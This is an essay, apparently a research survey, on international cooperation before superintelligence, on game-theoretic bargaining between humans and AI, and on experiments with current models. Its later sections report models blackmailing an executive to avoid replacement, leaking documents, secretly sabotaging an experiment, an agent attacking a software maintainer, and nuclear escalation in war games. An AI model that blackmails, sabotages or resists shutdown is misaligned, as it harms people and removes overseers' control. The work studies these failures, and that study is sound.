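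For example, Amodei writes that regulators in the United States and Europe typically take seven to eight years to approve a new drug. Even if a superintelligence found a cure for ageing on its first day, many people could die before they received it. Speeding up clinical trials might then save more lives than building superintelligence sooner.

Military technology may spread sooner than civilian technology. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. If so, a lead of a year or two could be decisive in war long before AI transformed hospitals. But if armed forces also need years to change their equipment and training, rivals will have more time to respond and governments will have more time to negotiate.

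Kapoor and his colleagues want to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. A country can strengthen its computer security or prepare for pandemics without other countries' agreement. These measures would help against many human attackers, but would do less against a misaligned superintelligence if one could arise inside a company before the rest of society had adapted.

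### AI as an aid to agreement

States may be unable to cooperate deeply until they have some powerful AI to help them. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help leaders foresee the consequences of their decisions and coordinate to avoid war. Less capable systems might also help, by searching for compromises that human negotiators had missed or by checking a country's list of its data centres against satellite images and electricity use. Such checks would make it easier for parties to an agreement to verify that the others comply. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, seeing that the other side is holding back can replace trust.

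Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 would have made little sense because safety researchers would not have known how to use the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show far more of the behaviour that worries researchers, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

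But if current models are good enough for this research, nobody needs to build a superintelligence first. The same may be true of diplomacy and verification. States could use limited AI tools to reach an agreement before anyone builds a superintelligence, as the cooperation-first claim requires. If only a superintelligence could make states cooperate, someone would have to build it safely while they were still divided, which supporters of the claim think is the dangerous part.

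AI could also make agreement harder. A system that can find a hidden data centre could help its owner hide one. Amodei warns that an AI adviser on strategy, a "virtual Bismarck", could help a government seize power, and Bostrom thinks systems close to AGI might raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Governments would also have to trust any AI that checked compliance. The United States and China would probably each reject an inspector built by the other, though they might test one together or each use their own. AI's benefits for diplomacy are mostly a forecast, and they depend on whether states use it to reassure one another or to gain an advantage.

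### Agreements among some states or all

In *Global, selective, or both?*, von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge argue that governments do not have to choose between universal cooperation and none. They define global cooperation as including all the major AI powers, above all the United States and China. Selective cooperation involves at least two governments but leaves out at least one major AI power.

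Official positions are much further apart. A UN advisory body said in 2023 that AI governance must be universal, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has warned against rules made by a small group of countries. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge think which countries should join an agreement depends on the goal, the type of AI, and whether governments are regulating its development or its use. Military alliances are selective by nature. Allies can gain from withholding an advanced chip that a rival can't make, but they gain much less from withholding one the rival already makes. For AI weapons, by contrast, Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge think only global agreements are useful. Nuclear governance combines both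 kinds of agreement, with a treaty that nearly every state has joined and smaller groups that control trade or intercept shipments.

Superintelligence looks more like the weapons case. If a single project could cause a global catastrophe, an agreement that left out a country capable of running such a project would leave much of the danger in place. But countries that could not build a superintelligence might not have to sign at first. An agreement between just the United States and China could cover most of the immediate danger, provided they could stop other countries from catching up or persuade them to join later.

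Because AI has so many uses, a government may refuse to share even harmless technology with a rival. Software for drones that inspect building sites, for example, might also guide military drones. A selective agreement can also make a global one harder to reach if the countries outside it believe its members mainly want to hold them back.

### Which views reject cooperation

Few of these views reject cooperation entirely. Deterrence by sabotage comes closest because it relies on threats rather than a treaty, but rivals would still need some shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. Some people oppose any slowdown because they think it would help China. They reject an agreement to restrain AI, although they may still want an agreement among allies.

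Amodei wanted democracies to cooperate even when he thought global restraint was impossible. He now wants global coordination as well, but would not delay the other steps until it is achieved. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge argue only that cooperation need not always be global. The warning about tyranny applies to one form of global cooperation, a permanent authority with the power to stop AI everywhere.

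The other arguments are about timing. Bostrom would not wait for an agreement if waiting led to more deaths than the agreement prevented, though on his assumptions people should wait years for one that greatly reduced a high risk. Those who hope AI will help states cooperate want some AI to come first. This contradicts the claim that cooperation must come before superintelligence only if that AI has to be superintelligent. Kapoor and his colleagues do not reject cooperation either, but if change is as slow as they expect, governments may have more time to arrange it.

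## Whether humans and AI could strike a bargain that holds

Countries settle most of their disputes without fighting, because war causes both sides losses that a deal would avoid. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether humans and AI could do the same. He imagines an AI that has goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate what people will do, and is about as powerful as they are. If such an AI would keep a bargain with people who were still fighting each other, humans would not need to unite to have peace with AI.

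### The bargaining model of war

Goldstein uses James Fearon's 1995 model. Humans and an AI want the same pot of resources, worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a share *d* of it. The AI wins with probability *p*, so fighting gives it *p*(1 − *d*) on average and gives humans (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The AI will accept any share of at least *p*(1 − *d*). Humans will accept any deal that leaves them at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so they will give the AI at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the humans' minimum.) If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side can expect 0.4 from war, so both will accept a deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is always *d* wide, because the two sides are dividing what the war would have destroyed.

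This calculation doesn't require humans to cooperate with one another. Uniting might make them stronger and so improve their terms, but they could reach a peaceful deal either way. If uniting raised their chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the AI's share would fall to between 0.24 and 0.44.

On these assumptions, rational opponents would never fight, yet wars happen. Political scientists explain wars by looking for what stopped the two sides from reaching or keeping a deal. Goldstein expects some of these obstacles to be unusually serious between humans and AI.

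### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides need to agree roughly on *p*. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and war would still destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects to get 0.56 of the pot by fighting. Together they want 1.12 from a pot of 1, so no deal can satisfy both. With milder overconfidence, such as 60% each, they would want 0.96 in total and could still agree.

Goldstein expects large errors in estimates of who would win a war between humans and AI, partly because developers measure AI with tests that have little to do with war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of victory. The two sides would also have no earlier war of this kind to learn from. They might fight over computer networks rather than land, and germs and poison gas would not affect software. Developers also have little insight into how their systems reach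 decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

Uncertainty would not prevent a deal if both sides shared it. But Goldstein thinks humans and AI might analyse the same evidence differently, and each would have a reason to bluff. People might also refuse to believe that software could fight them. People certain of winning would offer the AI at most 0.2 of the pot, while an AI with an even chance would accept no less than 0.4.

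He recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. States could do this while remaining enemies. But their rivalry might make the errors worse, since a government that hides its weapons from other governments may also hide them from an AI trying to judge how strong humans are.

### When one side is growing stronger

A deal can fail even if both sides know their odds of winning a fight. When power is shifting, the side whose odds are falling may prefer to fight before they fall further. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from gaining on it.

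This example uses invented numbers but follows Goldstein's two-round set-up. Humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each round. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes both pots, and the war destroys 20% of each. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war in the first round and a 95% chance in the second.

1. If humans attack in the first round, they have an 80% chance of getting 80% of two pots. This is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28.
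2. If they keep the peace, the most they can get in the first round is the whole pot, worth 1.
3. In the second round, a war would be worth only 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, to them. An AI that bargains hard will offer no more than that, which brings their total to 1.04.

Humans therefore attack, and would do so even if the AI were as generous as its interests allowed. The AI could expect 0.76 from a war in the second round, so it might leave humans as much as 0.24, but their total would still be only 1.24.

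War leaves both sides with 1.6 to share, while peace would leave them 2. They would both prefer a deal that gave humans 1.5 and the AI 0.5, since the AI can expect only 0.32 from a war in the first round. But humans can collect at most 1 of their 1.5 before the AI becomes stronger. The AI would then have to hand over another 0.5, which would leave it with less than it could win by fighting. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later.

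Capping the AI's capability could solve the problem. The table gives the total humans can expect with and without a cap that holds the AI's chance of winning in the second round at 50%.

| | Humans attack at once | Peace with an AI that bargains hard | Peace with an AI that takes only its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's chance rises to 95% | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Cap holds AI's chance at 50% | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

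With the cap, both humans and the AI do better by keeping the peace. The cap need not be this strict. Against an AI that bargains hard, peace is better for humans as long as the AI's chance in the second round stays below 65%. Between 65% and 90%, whether peace is better for humans depends on how much the AI will concede.

Goldstein expects a large power shift because developers have reliably improved AI by using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve itself. Sudden gains worry him most. Fearon argued that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually, so slowing AI development might help even without a permanent cap.

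A cap would require cooperation among states. If one country limited its AI while others kept improving theirs, humans everywhere would still face a much stronger AI in the second round. Every state capable of building such an AI would have to comply, and the others would need a way to check that it had. This gives some support to the claim that cooperation must come first, but only for a narrow agreement on AI. A cap that held AI near human level would also rule out superintelligence while it lasted.

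The AI might object to the cap, since greater ability would help it achieve its other goals. Humans and the AI could then end up bargaining over its right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to improve would shift power towards the AI. An off switch would shift power towards humans, since an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation. He compares these disputes to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage. States would therefore find a cap easiest to impose before any AI was strong enough to resist it.

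### Keeping a war limited

If humans and an AI did fight, both would do better in a limited war than in a total one. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

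Human enemies often reach lasting bargains without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they settle on focal points, limits so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

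An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in a war. Any copy of it might be able to fight, and bombing its data centres could kill people who live nearby. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating some similarities between the two sides. Governments could publish a list matching each human city with a group of computers, so that both sides knew what they would lose if they attacked. They could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might stay limited to a border dispute. Creating that territory would require considerable agreement among governments, which would have to choose the land and give up any claims to it.

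### Contracts and property for AIs

Goldstein also hopes that trade would make peace more valuable. He and the law professor Peter Salib develop this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They start with what they expect under current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property and gives it no rights. The numbers are illustrative, and the AI's result comes first.

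| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. A company has good reason to do this to a misaligned AI, because a replacement that shares more of the company's goals would be worth more. The company would keep the profit from replacing the AI, but everyone would share the risk. An AI that expected police and armies to support its owner might try to disable them too.

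Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, since it already expects humans to shut it down. Promising not to shut it down seems more likely to work. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that would bar companies from deleting an AI but still let them put it to work for their own purposes.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
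| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI now does better by obeying an owner who exploits it than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. The result is a fragile kind of peace. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from attacking, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

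Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Humans could always profit more by putting the AI's computers to another use, and legislators could repeal the law. If people expected the AI to become stronger, they would have a further reason to break their word soon, and an AI that realized this would again choose to attack first.

A contract in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would fail for a different reason. If the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small agreements. An AI that wanted computing power, for example, could design a vaccine for a company in exchange for time on the company's machines. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side delivered first would risk getting nothing in return.

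Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property, and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. In their model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings in 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 deals, trade has brought each side 5,001. Either side, human or AI, should therefore prefer trading to attacking if it expects to make at least that many deals.

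This calculation treats a deal in the distant future as worth just as much as one today. Without that assumption, trade can be worth less than attacking no matter how many deals there are, though Salib and Goldstein think that relaxing it would generally mean only that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, compared with 5,000 from attacking. With their numbers, trade is worth more than attacking only if the value of a deal falls by less than 0.06% from one to the next. At one deal a day, that is about 20% a year, so a fairly patient AI might still choose trade. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If there were a 1% chance after each deal that the AI would stop needing humans, trade would again be worth too little to prevent an attack.

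Even when trade is worth enough, the two sides face a stag hunt, because each should still attack if it expects the other to. If a lasting peace were worth 6,000 to each side, each should keep it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If peace were worth 10,000, about 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. At that stage people could make AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly and therefore more convincing sign of good faith.

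They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all these traders were human, and none could expect to stop needing the other side within a few years.

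### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious worry is that humans will eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with the theory of comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant who charges $300 an hour would take a full hour. She should still hire the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its servers, if that freed its scarce computer chips for something it valued more.

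Whether such a bargain holds depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a more capable AI might solve this problem by inventing better energy sources.

Rights might also help an AI prepare for war. It could trade peacefully for years, buy computers and political influence, and attack once it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would have attacked anyway, so in most cases rights would at worst delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could make the eventual war harder for humans to win.

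Their reply relies on the first table being right. They acknowledge that relations between humans and AI might instead resemble a stag hunt from the start. In that case the two sides might have stayed at peace without new rights, and making the AI richer could add to the danger.

One proposal for reducing the risk would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. It would also impose duties, such as not buying weapons. Courts could enforce these duties with fines, since an AI with property would have something to lose. As a last resort, a system could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This would harm the AI far more than it would harm people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware.

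The proposal also makes sense only for an AI that will still want its earnings later. In AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argued for giving AIs the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, but only if their goals are fairly consistent across many situations. He did not think such rights made sense for the models of the time, such as Claude 4.5 Opus.

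### Who can promise for humanity

Both of these analyses treat humanity as a single player. Salib and Goldstein point out that models of war usually treat a whole country this way. But humanity, unlike a country, has no government that can sign a treaty and order its army to stop fighting. In the comments on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a LessWrong summary of Goldstein's paper, one reader objected that neither humans nor AIs were likely to be unified. The reply addressed only the AIs, suggesting that they might learn to make decisions together.

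An AI that wanted a promise from humanity would need one from every government that could harm it. An American law on AI property would not bind China, or even a later Congress. Governments can also have domestic political reasons to break a promise. Goldstein worries that leaders might attack AI systems to distract voters who had lost their jobs to AI, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract from problems at home.

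The number of governments making promises can matter even when none of them is especially hostile. The AI from earlier sections does better to strike first if the chance of a human attack is above one third. If a single world government had a 5% chance of attacking, the AI would wait. But if ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40%, and the AI would strike. This overstates the difference, because one country's attack would be easier to survive than the whole world's. Still, the number of possible attackers is a better reason than human quarrelsomeness to think that division could make a bargain harder to keep.

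A state that broke a capability cap could do great damage. In the two-round example, humans facing an AI that bargains hard get a payoff of 1.4 if the cap holds and 1.04 if it fails, compared with 1.28 from attacking at once. They should therefore keep the peace only if they think the cap has more than a two-thirds chance of holding. If the cap depended on five states that were each 90% likely to comply, it would have only a 59% chance of holding. Governments that stopped trusting the cap might then attack AI facilities in other countries, which could start a war between states as well.

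One state's refusal to let AIs own property or make contracts would matter less, because an AI could do business in countries that honoured its contracts. Those countries would get benefits such as vaccines, which would give others a reason to change their laws. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could therefore begin in a single country, without a global agreement. But rivals might see that country's growing wealth and technology as a threat, and attack the AI to weaken its partner.

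Goldstein sees some use in divisions between countries. He suggests giving AI systems a strong national identity and some political and legal rights, so that they would be loyal to existing countries rather than to one another. This might make a joint AI uprising less likely, but it could also draw AIs into any war between those countries.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. If an AI could prove that it would never use its future strength to demand more, the proof would solve the commitment problem in the two-round example. But developers cannot yet check what goals an AI has, so people would have little reason to accept such a proof today. The commitment would also bind only the AI, which would still have to decide whether to trust dozens of governments.

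### AI too strong to bargain with

Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He does not think models of strategic conflict apply to a vastly stronger AI, any more than they apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of the resources at stake, it would demand at least 99.8% of those resources. The model still allows a deal, but the AI would lose very little by taking the rest.

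Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They write that giving such systems rights would make no difference, because "we are dead either way". But they do not think every superintelligence would be this strong. Some might still need human labour, or be deterred by what people could destroy before losing.

Goldstein assumes that human-level power covers a wide "middle" of the range of AI abilities. One commenter on his LessWrong post rejected this assumption. If AI passed through the middle in a few months, there would be little time for trade to build trust. Another commenter thought an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane than a war with a rival, leaving nobody to negotiate with.

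A cap on AI capabilities could keep AI weak enough for humans to bargain with it. That gives states a reason to agree on a cap before anyone builds a superintelligence, whether or not they settle their other disputes. But if states later lifted the cap, the AI could become so capable that it no longer had reason to keep its promises.

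## How present AI models behave when threatened or placed in conflicts

A bargain or a peace treaty can calm an AI only if what humans do affects how the AI behaves. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have put current language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, into several kinds of conflict. Their experiments are relevant to the three mechanisms in the threat argument: fear of attack, habits learned from warring makers, and a treaty as evidence of what humanity wants.

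### Models that learn they will be replaced

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, each acting as an email assistant at a fictional firm. In one scenario the model learned that an executive was having an affair and would replace the model later that day. In some versions Anthropic also gave the model a goal that the firm was abandoning, such as serving American interests. Anthropic counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive. In a second scenario the firm guaranteed that it would not replace the model, but a rival firm that shared the model's goal asked the model for secret documents.

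The table shows how often six of the models did harm, as a percentage of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked a document, in a single run.

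Some models acted against the executive when they faced only a threat of replacement, even if the replacement would have had the same goals. This supports the fear mechanism. But models that faced no threat still leaked documents, so avoiding threats to an AI would not guarantee that it did no harm. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed the executive when it faced only a threat, but it did so in 80% of runs when it also had a goal to protect. In a more contrived scenario with both a threat and a goal conflict, seven of ten models usually made a choice that led to the executive's death.

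Some models justified blackmail by writing that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they doubted the executive's assurances about the new system, in some cases because he was having an affair. Those that cited the affair were judging how he would treat an AI by how he treated another person. In the threat argument, a superintelligence would make this kind of inference about humanity, whereas these models made it about one man who was about to shut them down. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a drive to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

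A model might act afraid without feeling anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training pushes models to play a human-like character, and that they may develop internal mechanisms that imitate emotions.

The scenarios were artificial. Anthropic deliberately closed off the honest ways out and adjusted the prompts until two of its own models misbehaved often. It knew of no such case in real use. The percentages therefore show how often models misbehave when they have no honest way out, but are weak evidence of how often a model will harm anyone in ordinary work.

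Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The experiment may therefore understate the danger. But a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour, so nobody knows what the model actually concluded. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the same problem for questions about war.

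### What newer models do

heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has earned a perfect score on this Anthropic test, with no blackmail. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because it was trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on them, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

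*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the blackmail mainly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar role, the model continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, doing what AIs in such stories often do. It behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

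The researchers then trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour close to zero.

These results suggest that the model acted from learned habits more than from fear. The threat of replacement stayed the same, but the model responded differently because it had learned from different texts. Anthropic made this change without an agreement between states or companies.

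Newer models fail in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. The laboratory was about to run an experiment that would stop an AI from saying it withdrew its consent, which the model might object to. Each model went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

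In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The model committed secret sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test does not clearly explain its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

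In another scenario, a company founder was cheating his investors. GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs, but in another it warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. A model that sees people wronging one another may therefore side with the victims, whereas according to the threat argument, an AI would draw a conclusion about humans in general.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

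### Models as leaders of nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks to that level. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

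Models did not reliably respond to an opponent's restraint with restraint of their own. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game lasted seven turns. Each of these two pairings played only one game, but the results suggest that restraint lasts if both sides show it, and that otherwise it encourages the other side to attack.

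The circumstances of a game could matter as much as the opponent. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale was 900 out of 1,000, compared with 175 in games without one. Payne notes that these games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The war games are mainly evidence of habits the models have learned. Payne suggests that the models may treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because they learned from Cold War writing that did so. The games also give some indication of what might happen if governments relied on such models in a crisis, but they cannot show whether an AI fears humanity, because each model was playing a human leader whose enemy was another state.

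*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an earlier war-game study with similar results. In that 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones.

The results also depend on details that should not matter. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models make different decisions when researchers reword a crisis scenario or rerun it. Some also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether a language's cultural associations can strengthen restraint. If they can, a model's attitude to war depends partly on which writers it is imitating.

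### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

A simpler way to see whether a model responds to how it is treated is to have it play the prisoner's dilemma many times against the same opponent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on this and other games. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often four models cooperated, depending on the opponent's previous move.

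| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reciprocated both good and bad treatment. GPT-5 Nano was hostile no matter how its opponent behaved, and Llama 3.3 70B was slightly kinder to opponents who betrayed it. Whether a model becomes hostile because of how others treat it therefore depends on the model, and can change from one version to the next. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Affonso tested the most advanced models only once in each pairing, so the exact figures for those models are uncertain.

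The tenth and last round is especially relevant to whether an AI would keep a bargain, because the opponent can no longer punish a betrayal. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through the ninth round but never in the tenth. An AI that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro might keep its promises to humans only while they could retaliate.

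Unconditional cooperation can invite exploitation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied a small reasoning model over 250 games. When the opponent always cooperated, the model gradually identified this strategy and began to exploit it. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in all 23 that remained. Other opponents simply copied the model's previous move. After both sides had defected several times, the model increasingly misclassified these opponents as players who would never cooperate, and so kept defecting. This resembles a security dilemma, in which a false belief about the other side keeps the conflict going.

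A model's statements are a poor predictor of what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that a model could send a conciliatory message just before defecting again. This is a problem for Carayannis and Draper's suggestion that a young superintelligence could show goodwill by signing a peace treaty.

The method affects the results here too. When models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) wrote a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing round by round, 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt favoured cooperation. All these games reward players with points, and a model that betrays an opponent for points may not do the same to a person.

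### What models read about AI and about people

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on writing about hostile AI makes models misaligned. They trained four versions of a small model from scratch, changing only the texts about AI. Then they asked each version what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one, the AI could make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The percentages are how often each version chose the misaligned option.

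| Texts about AI | Situations the added texts covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they still helped after further safety training. When both versions were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The version with extra texts about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after that training. Tice and colleagues caution that their models were far less capable than the leading ones and only had to choose between two written answers.

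The study supports the idea that models learn habits from text, but it does not show that they learn hostility from human wars, because the added texts described how AIs behave. Training a model to fight might have a stronger effect than having it read about fighting. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour made models misaligned much more broadly, and their own examples of good AI behaviour did not prevent this. A state that trained an AI for war might therefore also change how it behaves outside war, but none of these studies tested this.

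Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer to testing whether an AI judges people by how they treat one another. They trained copies of one model on documents that differed mainly in the motives they gave to people who use chatbots, such as helping others or exploiting them. Copies that read about exploitative users became distrustful of people, and of chatbot users in particular. They also put copies into groups that shared a limited resource. A single copy trained on the exploitative documents privately planned to mislead the others and led every group it joined to use up the resource.

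Kumar and colleagues' models came to trust people less and, in the shared-resource test, behaved worse. Training on texts about misaligned AI did not have the same effect, so the models seem to have learned something about people. This is the best experimental support for the threat argument's central premise, that how humans treat each other can change how an AI treats humans. It fits the fear mechanism better than the idea that a treaty would serve as evidence, which requires an AI that already wants to do what humanity wants.

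A treaty would also be only one influence among many in a model's training text. Kumar and colleagues saw beliefs shift when the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the pretraining text was about five billion tokens, or pieces of words. A peace treaty is a few thousand words long, and even with years of news coverage it would be a small addition to centuries of writing about war. Developers could have a larger effect by choosing or writing the training texts, and could do so while states were still enemies.

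### Whether peace between states would affect a model

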